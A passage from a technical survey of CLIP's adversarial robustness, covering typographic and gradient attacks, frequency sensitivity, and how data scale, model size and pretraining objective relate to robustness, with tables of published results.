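When looking for duplicates, Radford and colleagues had already found that different photographs of soccer balls or of the same flower species can be almost identical in CLIP's embedding space. Deleting the test images closest to training images may therefore remove the typical, easy ones, so accuracy would fall even if CLIP had never trained on a copy. With a separate duplicate detector, they estimated that overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of 35 datasets. ObjectNet can't overlap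 with CLIP's training set, because its photographs are newer, and the best CLIP model beats the ResNet-101 there by about 40 points.

### Written words as an attack

CLIP learns from captions and from pictures that contain writing, and it often labels an image by the words in it. In March 2021 OpenAI showed that sticking a paper note reading "iPod" to an apple could make CLIP label the apple an iPod. Such typographic attacks need no gradients or other access to the model, but anyone looking at the picture can see them.

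RoZ includes two test sets built this way. Each ImageNet-T photograph has the name of a random wrong class in eight places, and each CIFAR-10-T picture has such a name in four places.

| Architecture | Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-T accuracy | Assigned to the written class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 68.7% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
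| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4% | 45.1% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.2% | 80.1% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9% | 45.6% | 25.1% |
| ResNet-50x16 | CLIP | 70.7% | 28.0% | 50.2% |

The ordinary classifiers lose four to seven points of accuracy, presumably because the letters cover part of the object, and they almost never choose the written class. Among the CLIP encoders, the largest ResNet chooses the written class most often, and the transformer with small patches chooses it about twice as often as the one with large patches. Perhaps encoders that resolve finer detail recognize the words better. On CIFAR-10-T, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP chose the written class for 99.4% of images. The lettering also hides much of such a small picture, and the ordinary ResNet-50 was only 13.9% accurate even though it chose the written class for just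 8.2% of images.

Fort's *Pixels still beat text*, a follow-up to his first experiments, tested handwritten stickers and adversarial perturbations on the same images. He wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names by hand, scanned them and pasted them onto the test images. With the correct name on every picture, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 images rose from 87.37% to 100%. A sticker with a wrong name usually changed the answer to that name. Fort then ran his gradient attack on the images with stickers, and CLIP chose whichever third class he targeted. In one example, a "deer" sticker made CLIP label a bird a deer, and adding a faint perturbation made it label the same picture an automobile with 98% probability.

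The position of the perturbation mattered. When Fort changed only the pixels outside the sticker, the automobile still got 96%. When he changed only the sticker's pixels, by the same amount, the attack often failed. He suggested that the sticker's small area might be the reason. When he cut out an attacked sticker and pasted it onto other images, CLIP mostly went back to the class of the real object. As in his earlier post, these are chosen examples with no overall success rate, and he doesn't state the perturbation budget. They do show that a strong, correct clue in an image doesn't protect it from attack. The stickers made classification perfect on average, but the attack remained about as easy as before.

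### Average accuracy and the worst case

Tests of natural shifts and tests of attacks measure different quantities. For a natural shift, the tester draws images from some new distribution $D'$ and counts correct answers:

$$A_{\text{natural}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[f(x)=y\big].$$

For an attack, an image counts only if the model is right at every point within the budget:

$$A_{\text{robust}}(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big].$$

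Accuracy under natural changes is an average over images, while robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies every point in a small ball around it correctly. The earlier cat-and-dog example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that the margin of 0.04 changes linearly with the pixel values, and that every gradient value has a size of 0.0001. An attack at 1/255 then cuts the margin by 0.059 and changes the label, while moving each value up or down at random by the same amount typically changes the margin by only 0.00015. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that random signs erase the margin is below one in $10^{15{,}000}$. A tester could therefore classify billions of noisy copies of this cat without seeing an error, even though the image counts as an error in robust accuracy.

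High accuracy on sketches or new viewpoints therefore does not guarantee any level of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy on such images either, because a new viewpoint changes most pixels by much more than 1/255 and takes the image outside the perturbation ball. Taori and colleagues compared the two kinds of robustness in ImageNet models that used a robustness technique or extra data. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had practically no correlation with effective robustness to PGD attacks (−0.05) and a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to ordinary image corruptions.

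Video allows a test that falls between ordinary natural changes and adversarial ones. Testers score the model on the frame it handles worst among about twenty neighboring frames that look nearly alike. CLIP's accuracy drops from 95.3% on the original frames to 89.2% on the worst ones in ImageNet-Vid, and from 95.2% to 88.5% in Youtube-BB. These drops of six to seven points are much smaller than the drop from a gradient search over all pixel changes of up to 1/255, which reduces CLIP's accuracy to nearly zero.

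Adversarially trained models show some benefit on these videos. Taori and colleagues measured an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 on Youtube-BB. But such models also lose accuracy on ordinary images, so the ResNet-50s among them scored on average 8.5 points lower on ImageNet-Vid and 0.7 points lower on Youtube-BB than a ResNet-50 trained without a robustness technique.

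### Explanations for the fragility

Wang and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness under attack to the lack of adversarial examples in its training. Mao and colleagues' results support this, since fine-tuning on attacked images added about 31 points of robust accuracy. But ordinary ImageNet classifiers weren't trained on adversarial examples either, and on ImageNet they withstand larger perturbations than CLIP, so something else must account for the difference.

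#### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traced adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in real images that help to predict the class but that a small change in the pixels can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

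In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong class, then relabeled it with that class, so that a slightly altered dog was labeled "cat". To a person, every label in the new set looks wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set classified unaltered test images correctly far more often than chance. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the chosen class.

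The relabeling experiment is an intervention, but it was done on ordinary classifiers in 2019, before CLIP existed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that fragile features account for much of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The idea would fit CLIP well, because a fragile pattern can hold across photographs from many sources. It would then help CLIP on new natural images and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. CLIP's accuracy figures alone can't show whether this happens, and a direct test would require repeating the relabeling experiment on image-text pairs.

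Two later papers qualify the theory. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, so a perturbation that looks like noise may still be related to something people recognize. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images do not use non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. It calls these "adversarial bugs".

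#### Mid and high frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture, such as the broad shape of an object, and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the frequencies that attacks on CLIP depend on. They removed progressively more high frequencies from 1,000 ImageNet images and compared each embedding with that of the unfiltered image. The embeddings of clean images and of images with random noise of up to 4/255 changed slowly, while those of attacked images changed abruptly, even when the attack had used only 1/255.

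Adversarial perturbations confined to low frequencies changed the embedding little at small budgets. They needed about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency ones did at 2/255, and at that size they left visible waves in the image.

These interventions on CLIP establish that small-budget attacks work through the middle and high frequencies. They do not establish why CLIP is sensitive there, because Nie and colleagues changed the images and the perturbations but never the encoder's training. Their explanation is that CLIP gives too much predictive weight to fine patterns. This fits poorly with their own filtering test, in which clean embeddings barely depended on those patterns, and an encoder can be sensitive to a frequency band without relying on it. Radford and colleagues had noticed the same sensitivity without any attack, when photographs of fur or stripes sometimes got surprisingly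 dissimilar embeddings after two programs resized them by different methods.

Nie and colleagues report that the preference for these bands is consistent across large vision-language models, but their comparison doesn't explain why attacks on CLIP can succeed with smaller perturbations than attacks on an ImageNet classifier. Their test-time defense builds on the filtering result.

#### The gap between image and text embeddings

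CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the shared space, and even a well-matched image and caption have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) reasoned that an unnatural image might get closer to captions than real photographs can. They searched for single images that match many captions at once by raising each image's lowest cosine similarity with any of the captions. One such image scored about 0.54 with the titles of ten famous artworks, while the artworks scored 0.27 to 0.33. Another, aimed at 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 99.9% of their real validation images.

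To test whether the gap between image and text embeddings was responsible, they moved all image and text embeddings a quarter of the way toward each other. The image that had outscored 99.9% of real photographs now outscored 3.2%. A new image computed against the shifted model outscored 63.2%. The gap thus contributes to this weakness, but an attacker who knows it has been partly closed can still often succeed.

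The result doesn't carry over to imperceptible attacks. Starting from a natural photograph, Freiberger and colleagues used a budget of 15/255, and budgets of 10/255 or less worked poorly. The shift also has little reason to help against a change of label. As in the frog-and-airplane example, moving the image embedding by $\Delta$ changes the margin by $\Delta\cdot(v_1 - v_2)$. Adding the same vector $s$ to both text embeddings gives

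$$\Delta\cdot\big((v_1+s)-(v_2+s)\big) = \Delta\cdot(v_1-v_2),$$

so the attacker gains exactly as much as before, apart from small effects of rescaling the vectors to length one.

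## More data and larger models

CLIP's robustness to natural changes comes mostly from its training images. Later encoders, trained on more images and with more parameters, are harder to fool with some attacks but not others. Larger models are somewhat better at resisting visible alterations made without using the model's weights. Gradient attacks at 1/255 or 2/255 still fool CLIP on nearly every image, at every model size researchers have tested.

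### Thirty-six models and six kinds of alteration

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Their training sets ranged from ImageNet's 1.2 million images to about 22 billion images. Twelve of the models are versions of CLIP from several developers, and the rest include SigLIP, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder and ordinary classifiers. All of them classified ImageNet's validation images. The CLIP models used text descriptions, while most of the others used a classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

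The attacks fall into six categories:

- Random perturbations change an image's hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount.
- The first set of geometric masks lays a pattern of circles over the picture, as some CAPTCHAs do, at four levels of opacity.
- The second set uses grids of nested triangles or hexagons in seven configurations.
- In the COCO Objects attack, a program cuts the main object out of the photograph and pastes it onto a black background or onto one of two kinds of random noise. This covers 2,055 images.
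- ImageNet-C supplies corrupted photographs at five strengths.
- ImageNet-R supplies paintings and other renditions.

Zimmerli and colleagues computed the attack success rate (ASR) for each attack. ImageNet-R has no original photographs to compare with, so they estimated its ASR as the drop in accuracy from ordinary images of the same 200 classes to ImageNet-R, divided by the accuracy on the ordinary images. On 19 attacks where they could compute both the estimate and the actual ASR, the estimate was about 3 points too low on average, because models correctly classified some images after the attack that they had gotten wrong before it. They averaged the ASR within each category and then across the six categories, so ImageNet-R, a single test, counts as much as the seven masks of the second set.

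These alterations are easy to see, but people can still recognize the objects. Six volunteers sorted masked pictures into ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, even under the heaviest mask. Under that mask, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 69.1% for CLIP ViT-B/16, from 99.9% to 26.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and from almost 100% to 86.5% for the base-size DINOv2.

### Separating data from model size

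Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line to the average ASR, in percent, against the logarithm of the number of training images $D$, and another against the number of parameters $P$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D, \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} P.$$

A tenfold increase in data is thus associated with an ASR 3.16 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with an ASR 13.39 points lower. Two billion images is five times the size of CLIP's original training set of 400 million. Since $\log_{10} 5$ is about 0.70, the first line predicts that this increase would lower ASR by 0.70 × 3.16, or about 2.2 points, from 28.4% to 26.2%.

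Even this small gain may not come from the data. Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, and in this sample the two sizes have a correlation of 0.59, so the first line credits data with some of the effect of model size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} P.$$

With model size held fixed, the same fivefold increase in data predicts a fall of only 0.3 points. The rest of the original fall is associated with model size. Based on the listed sizes of the 36 models, a model with ten times the data has about 1.6 times the parameters on average, and a model 1.6 times as large has an ASR about 2.7 points lower in the joint fit. Adding the 0.46-point fall for ten times the data at fixed model size gives the original slope of about 3.16.

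Zimmerli and colleagues list 427.6 million parameters for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 306.7 million for an ordinary ViT-L. The difference is presumably CLIP's text encoder, which doesn't process the image. Including it lowers the ASR that the joint fit predicts by about 1.8 points, so CLIP looks slightly worse for its size than it is.

### Why CLIP lies off the trend

Most of the CLIP models have a higher ASR than the data line predicts for the size of their training sets, and the small ViT-B/32 models are furthest above it. Zimmerli and colleagues presume that image-text pairs from the web are of lower quality than curated images. When they fitted web-crawled and other datasets separately, both lines had a slope of about −4.4, but models trained on web-crawled data had an ASR roughly 6.6 points higher at the same dataset size. The pooled slope is shallower because the largest datasets come from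 the web.

DINOv2 is their main evidence for the value of curation. Its largest version, DINOv2-G, has the lowest ASR of all, 10.3%. It was trained on 142 million selected images. The data line predicts an ASR of 29.8% for that many images, and the joint fit, which also accounts for the model's 1.1 billion parameters, predicts 20.4%. Something other than scale therefore helps DINOv2 on these tests. It may be curation, but DINOv2 also has a different training objective and trains without text. The largest SigLIP models come close to its ASR with about 155 times as many images.

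Differences between datasets are easier to see when the architecture is the same. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four ViT-L/14 models trained on image-text pairs. Two are MetaCLIP models, whose developers chose web pairs by matching them to a list of metadata terms. The third was trained on DFN-2B, pairs that a filtering network selected for quality, and the fourth, EVA02, was trained on a mixture of two public web collections.

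| ViT-L/14 model | Training images | Average ASR | Random brightness | Heaviest circle mask | Strongest ImageNet-C damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 400M | 400 million | 27.1% | 15.0% | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| MetaCLIP FullCC | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 13.8% | 77.3% | 45.5% |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 24.0% | 9.7% | 87.7% | 41.6% |
| EVA02 | 2 billion | 18.5% | 8.7% | 69.8% | 29.6% |

The two MetaCLIP models are the clearest test of data volume, because their developers selected the images in the same way. Increasing the data from 400 million to 2.5 billion images lowered the average ASR by 2.8 points. The data line predicts a drop of 2.5 points and the joint fit only 0.4, so the joint fit may underestimate the effect of data on CLIP. But this is a single pair of models, and the one trained on less data did better on the two densest hexagon masks.

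Robustness also depends on which pairs a developer keeps. The DFN-2B model handles changes of color and brightness well but is the worst of the four under heavy masks. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that its quality filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects. EVA02 is the most robust model in nearly every test, which they attribute to its mixture of data sources. But unlike the other three, it uses a modified transformer and started from weights that had already gone through image-only pretraining, so its robustness can't be credited to the dataset alone.

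A comparison of two 86-million-parameter BEiTv2 models varies the labeled data used for fine-tuning instead. The model fine-tuned on ImageNet alone had an average ASR of 25.4%. The model fine-tuned first on ImageNet-21K, a larger labeled set of about 14 million images, and then on ImageNet had an average ASR of 20.1%. Much of the reduction came from a few attacks. For example, the ASR for pasting the object onto smooth random noise fell from 61.1% to 23.9%, while random color changes affected both models almost equally.

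Contrastive models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 27.9%, compared with 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones, but ASR varied widely within each group and the groups overlapped. The higher average for supervised models may have little to do with supervision, since all nine were trained on at most about 14 million images and two of them, including the ResNet-50, are among the smallest models in the study.

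### What these slopes leave out

Zimmerli and colleagues applied each of the six attacks as a fixed procedure, without using the model's gradients or searching for the version that would do the most harm to a given image. They also set no limit on how far the pixels could change. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are the same synthetic and natural shifts on which earlier studies measured average accuracy, so the slopes mainly describe how well models handle visible changes that were not optimized against them. The slopes don't directly measure the worst-case effect of small perturbations. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose testing whether the trends hold under gradient attacks.

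*Backdoor as Probe* attacked undefended CLIP encoders of different sizes with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. On its six general datasets, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 4.0% for ViT-B/32 and from 83.7% to 4.0% for the larger ViT-L/14. The attack success rates (ASR) were 94.8% and 95.2%, so the larger encoder was no more robust. Both encoders trained on the same 400 million pairs, and the joint fit of Zimmerli and colleagues would have given the larger one an ASR nearly 6 points lower.

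Over all 16 datasets, ViT-B/32 kept 3.3% accuracy and ViT-L/14 kept 1.7%, but this gap is due to PCAM, a set of tissue images. Without PCAM, both average 1.8%. ViT-B/16 averages about 0.6%, although it has almost as many parameters as ViT-B/32. Accuracy therefore does not follow encoder size, and the differences are too small to support a trend.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, extended the comparison to ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, which are about two and three times as large as ViT-L/14. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained both on about two billion image-text pairs. They attacked ImageNet images at 2/255 with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. They also tested versions adversarially fine-tuned with the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, which trains the encoder to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to the original.

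| Encoder | Clean accuracy, original | At 2/255, original | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | At 2/255, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 41.8% |

The original encoders had no measurable accuracy under attack, even with more parameters and five times the data. After fine-tuning, the largest model is the least robust, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest might be due to its smaller training batches. Going from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 brought a gain of less than one point, and the pretraining data also changed between the two.

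### The floor effect

The three encoders may differ in robustness even though they all score zero. A budget of 2/255 exceeds the smallest successful perturbation for nearly every image, so the score stays at zero even if one encoder takes a larger perturbation to fool than another, as long as both perturbations are within the budget.

Suppose that the typical image needs a perturbation of 0.2 pixel steps to fool encoder A and 0.4 to fool encoder B. Suppose also that the perturbations needed vary from image to image along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The share of images that survive is then:

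| Budget in pixel steps | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% | 75% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.0% |

Encoder B withstands perturbations twice as large as encoder A does on every kind of image, but at 2/255 their robust accuracy differs by only one percentage point. An experiment with 1,000 images would barely detect that difference, whereas the difference at 0.25/255 would be obvious. A test at 2/255 is still the right way to check whether an encoder is safe against an attacker with that budget, but it can't show how robustness changes with scale.

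Measuring the smallest successful budget avoids this problem. Wang, Jia and colleagues did this with DeepFool for six CLIP encoders, in what seems to be the only published comparison across CLIP sizes. The four ResNets are the most useful to compare because OpenAI trained them all on the same data. ResNet-50x4 and ResNet-50x16 are scaled-up versions of ResNet-50 that need roughly 4 and 16 times as much computation. The last two columns show accuracy at 8/255 under two weaker attacks, single-step FGSM and a query attack called NES.

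| CLIP encoder | Clean accuracy | Median smallest perturbation, in pixel steps | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 0.05 | 5.9% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 0.08 | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 66.3% | 0.08 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 70.7% | 0.13 | 14.6% | 49.0% |

All four ResNets have 0% accuracy under DeepFool and under an iterative gradient attack at 8/255, but the larger ones do seem harder to fool. The median perturbation needed to fool the largest is about two and a half times the one for the smallest. Wang, Jia and colleagues published the medians to one significant digit (0.0002 for the smallest and 0.0005 for the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7. The gain is tiny in absolute terms, since even the largest has a median of about an eighth of a pixel step.

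The encoders also rank roughly by size under the two weaker attacks, but this could partly reflect a weakness of the attacks. ResNet-50x16 takes 384 by 384 pixel images, which have nearly three times as many values as ResNet-50's, and a query attack such as NES has to estimate a gradient value for each one. With the same number of queries, the estimate gets noisier, so a larger input can protect a model from NES without making it more robust to an attacker who has the weights.

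Among the transformers, ViT-B/16 needed a slightly larger median perturbation than ViT-B/32 but kept less accuracy at 1/255. The two measures can disagree because the median describes the typical image, while accuracy at 1/255 depends on the few images that are hardest to fool. Wang, Jia and colleagues tested nothing as large as ViT-L/14, and no published study seems to compare the smallest successful budgets for ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14.

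### More pretraining images for the same architecture

Isolating the effect of data requires training the same network on datasets of different sizes and attacking each copy. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) came close to this with ordinary classifiers instead of CLIP. It tested vision transformers and ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million labeled images, all later fine-tuned on ImageNet, by attacking 1,000 images with full access to the weights. The largest set, JFT-300M, is an internal Google collection comparable in size to CLIP's training set.

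At a perturbation budget of 1/255, models pretrained on more data were more robust, and larger models tended to be more robust too. Among models trained on 300 million images, increasing size helped less against PGD beyond about 300 million parameters. ViT-L has 307 million, so on this evidence moving to ViT-H or a larger model would add little robustness.

Their PGD attack was weak by later standards. It took eight steps, each an eighth of a pixel intensity level, so a pixel value reached the edge of the budget only if all eight steps moved it in the same direction. Vanishing gradients may have weakened the attack further. If more data made the models more confident, some of the measured gain could come from failed attacks.

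*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that convolutional networks pretrained on large datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet were no more robust than those without the extra data. It tested the models with 40-step PGD and AutoAttack, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.01 (about 0.25/255 to 2.5/255). The smallest budget is too weak to push every model's accuracy to zero, so the result can't simply reflect scores of zero. The choice of attack made a large difference. At a budget of 0.001, one transformer design trailed another by 18.3 points under PGD and by 35.2 under AutoAttack.

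A later benchmark suggests that whether more pretraining data improves robustness depends on the architecture. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) ran AutoAttack at a range of budgets on models with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The extra data made plain vision transformers and ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network, more robust, but it made Swin transformers, which compute attention within local windows, less robust. The most robust model without adversarial training was a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Size correlated little with robustness among these models, which the paper attributes to all normally trained networks having poor robustness.

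Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from near zero, and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used it to test the effect of pretraining data again. The paper compared vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet (1.2 million images), on ImageNet-21K (14 million), or not at all, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Pretraining raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average, but ImageNet-21K was no better than ImageNet and slightly worse in some cases.

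None of these experiments used image-text pairs. A CLIP version could use existing models, since Zimmerli and colleagues list ViT-L/14 encoders trained on 400 million, 1.4 billion, 2 billion and 2.5 billion pairs. No study seems to have compared the smallest perturbations that fool each of these encoders. Fully separating the two factors would also require selecting every dataset by the same method, as with the two MetaCLIP models.

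## Other pretraining objectives

The CLIP encoders described so far all learned by matching images with texts, and neither more data nor more parameters protected them at 1/255 or 2/255, so the matching loss could be the cause. Encoders pretrained with other objectives also fail under small perturbations. Published comparisons disagree about which objective is least robust, and the ranking changes with the classifier on top of the encoder and the training recipe. Attacking the images during pretraining makes encoders much more robust.

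### What each loss rewards

CLIP's softmax loss raises the cosine between an image and its own text relative to every other text in the batch. SigLIP scores each pair separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau + b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and $b$ is a learned offset. In zero-shot use both models pick the text with the highest cosine, so an attacker has to erase the same kind of margin in either.

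DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn by self-distillation. A "student" network receives one altered copy of a picture and learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network given another copy. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The copies differ in crop, color and blur, whereas OpenAI altered CLIP's training images only by cropping. Self-distillation might therefore make an encoder more stable, but these alterations are random, and so much weaker than a gradient attack of the same size.

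A masked autoencoder learns to fill in missing pixels, and its loss doesn't reward similar embeddings for similar images. Its behavior under attack probably depends heavily on the later training that turns it into a classifier. An ordinary classifier learns from labels, and its loss doesn't reward telling two dogs apart, so it can place the embeddings of all dog images close together and leave more room between classes.

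None of these losses includes a term for the worst perturbation within a budget. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that some still leave models more vulnerable than others. They studied image-only contrastive learning, which pulls together two altered copies of a picture and pushes all other pictures away. Because the loss uses no labels, it also pushes apart pictures of the same class, which they call false negatives. This spreads the images evenly over the embedding sphere, so classes are less separated and many images lie near a boundary between classes.

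Their geometric derivation is loose because it treats a share of the sphere's surface area as a distance. In 512 dimensions, a region with 1/5,000 the area of another is less than 2% narrower. But their measurements support the claim about separation. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for a contrastive model trained with labels, and 1.19 times for one trained without them.

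CLIP also has false negatives. If one pair in a hundred shows a dog, then in a batch of 32,768 pairs the loss pushes each dog photograph away from the captions of about 330 other dogs. SigLIP's loss does the same. The effect may be weaker than in image-only contrastive learning, because two dog photographs with the same caption are also pulled toward the same text embedding.

### A controlled test on small images

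Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, with nearly the same image augmentations, and averaged the results of five runs. Some models used cross-entropy loss on labels. Others used a contrastive loss, either without labels or with labels so that only images of different classes were pushed apart. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
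|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Labels, contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| No labels, contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The contrastive form of the loss is not consistently harmful. With labels, it did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Removing the labels lowered the score by 10.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with the false-negative explanation. The experiment used no text and only 32-pixel-wide images, so the size of the effect can't be extrapolated to CLIP.

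### Two studies of the same kind of network

In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) compared publicly available pretrained networks on many vision tasks. As a side test, they attacked ImageNet classifiers built from these networks using 20 steps of PGD, with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 and a step size of one fifth of the budget. In their tests, for every architecture with a self-supervised version (trained without labels), the supervised version was less robust.

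Gupta and colleagues had also attacked ImageNet models and found contrastive models more fragile than supervised ones. The two studies overlap for ViT-B. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method that uses only images.

| Pretraining | Goldblum: clean | Goldblum: PGD at 1/255 | Goldblum: PGD at 2/255 | Gupta: clean | Gupta: PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 79.2% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 81.1% | 27.5% |
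| Labels, ImageNet-21K | 84.5% | 23.0% | 6.9% | | |
| MoCo v3, ImageNet | 82.9% | 55.4% | 39.5% | 76.7% | 2.4% |
| DINO, ImageNet | 83.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 78.0% | 14.1% |
| Masked autoencoder, ImageNet | 83.4% | 50.9% | 31.7% | | |
| CLIP, two billion web pairs | 85.2% | 47.9% | 28.4% | | |

The supervised models have almost the same accuracy under attack in both studies, but MoCo v3 has 55.4% in one and 2.4% in the other, probably because the studies trained it differently after pretraining. The clean accuracies in *Battle of the Backbones* are typical of networks fine-tuned in full on ImageNet labels. Masked autoencoders, for example, reach about 83% only after such fine-tuning. The clean accuracies of MoCo v3 and DINO in the other study are typical of a linear classifier on frozen embeddings.

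If this is right, Goldblum and colleagues measured how well each kind of pretraining prepares a network for ordinary fine-tuning, while Gupta and colleagues measured the embeddings that pretraining produced. Fine-tuning could also explain CLIP's 47.9%. In *Backdoor as Probe*, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had 0.0% accuracy on ImageNet at the same budget when it classified images using text descriptions.

Some of the robustness measured after fine-tuning may only reflect PGD's failure to find adversarial examples that exist. Fine-tuning recipes often blend training images or soften their labels, which can make the gradients less useful to an attacker, and *Battle of the Backbones* reports no AutoAttack results to check for this. The training recipe also seems to have a large effect. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels had 28.8% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 in one study, while another had 0.65% in a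 second study. The more robust one was also more accurate on clean images (80.4% against 76.7%), which points to a newer training recipe. The gap in robustness between these two models is larger than the gaps between most of the objectives.

Architecture has a comparable effect. A ConvNeXt-Base kept 55.3% at 1/255 after training on ImageNet labels alone, as much as the best self-supervised ViT-B.

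The choice of attack can also change which model ranks as more robust. In Gupta and colleagues' study, DINO beat the supervised ViT-B under AutoAttack at 0.25/255 (51.5% to 47.0%) but scored slightly lower under PGD at the same budget (58.0% to 59.6%). DINO uses no negative pairs, so the argument about false negatives doesn't apply to it directly. BYOL, which also uses none, did slightly better than the supervised ResNet-50, while the contrastive method SimCLR did worse.

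### Why the classifier on top matters

CLIP can use text embeddings as its classifier. An encoder trained without text needs either a linear probe, whose weights are learned from labeled images, or a nearest-neighbor rule, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images.

A text head and a linear probe both score class $k$ by a product $w_k\cdot u$ with the image embedding $u$. (For the linear probe, this leaves out a constant added to each score.) The margin between classes $a$ and $b$ is $m=(w_a-w_b)\cdot u$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels, then to a first approximation the smallest budget that erases the margin is

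$$\varepsilon^{*} \approx \frac{m}{\|J^{\top}(w_a-w_b)\|_1}.$$

An encoder's measured robustness depends partly on the classification head, so replacing CLIP's text descriptions with a linear probe can change it even if the encoder's weights stay the same. A nearest-neighbor rule has no useful gradient because its answer jumps from one label to another, so the attacker has to optimize the change in the embedding instead. Comparing CLIP with a text head to DINOv2 with a linear probe therefore mixes the effect of the pretraining objective with that of the head.

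*Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, by Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), avoids part of this problem with a label-free attack. With full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 to 1.2% on a dataset of pet breeds and 0.0% on a dataset of dishes. The larger ViT-L/14 fell to 7.0% and 0.2%.

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DINOv2 only by transfer. Their target was a DINOv2 ViT-L/14 that classified pet breeds.

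| Model used to compute the attack | Accuracy with a linear probe | Accuracy with nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 38.1% | 41.0% |
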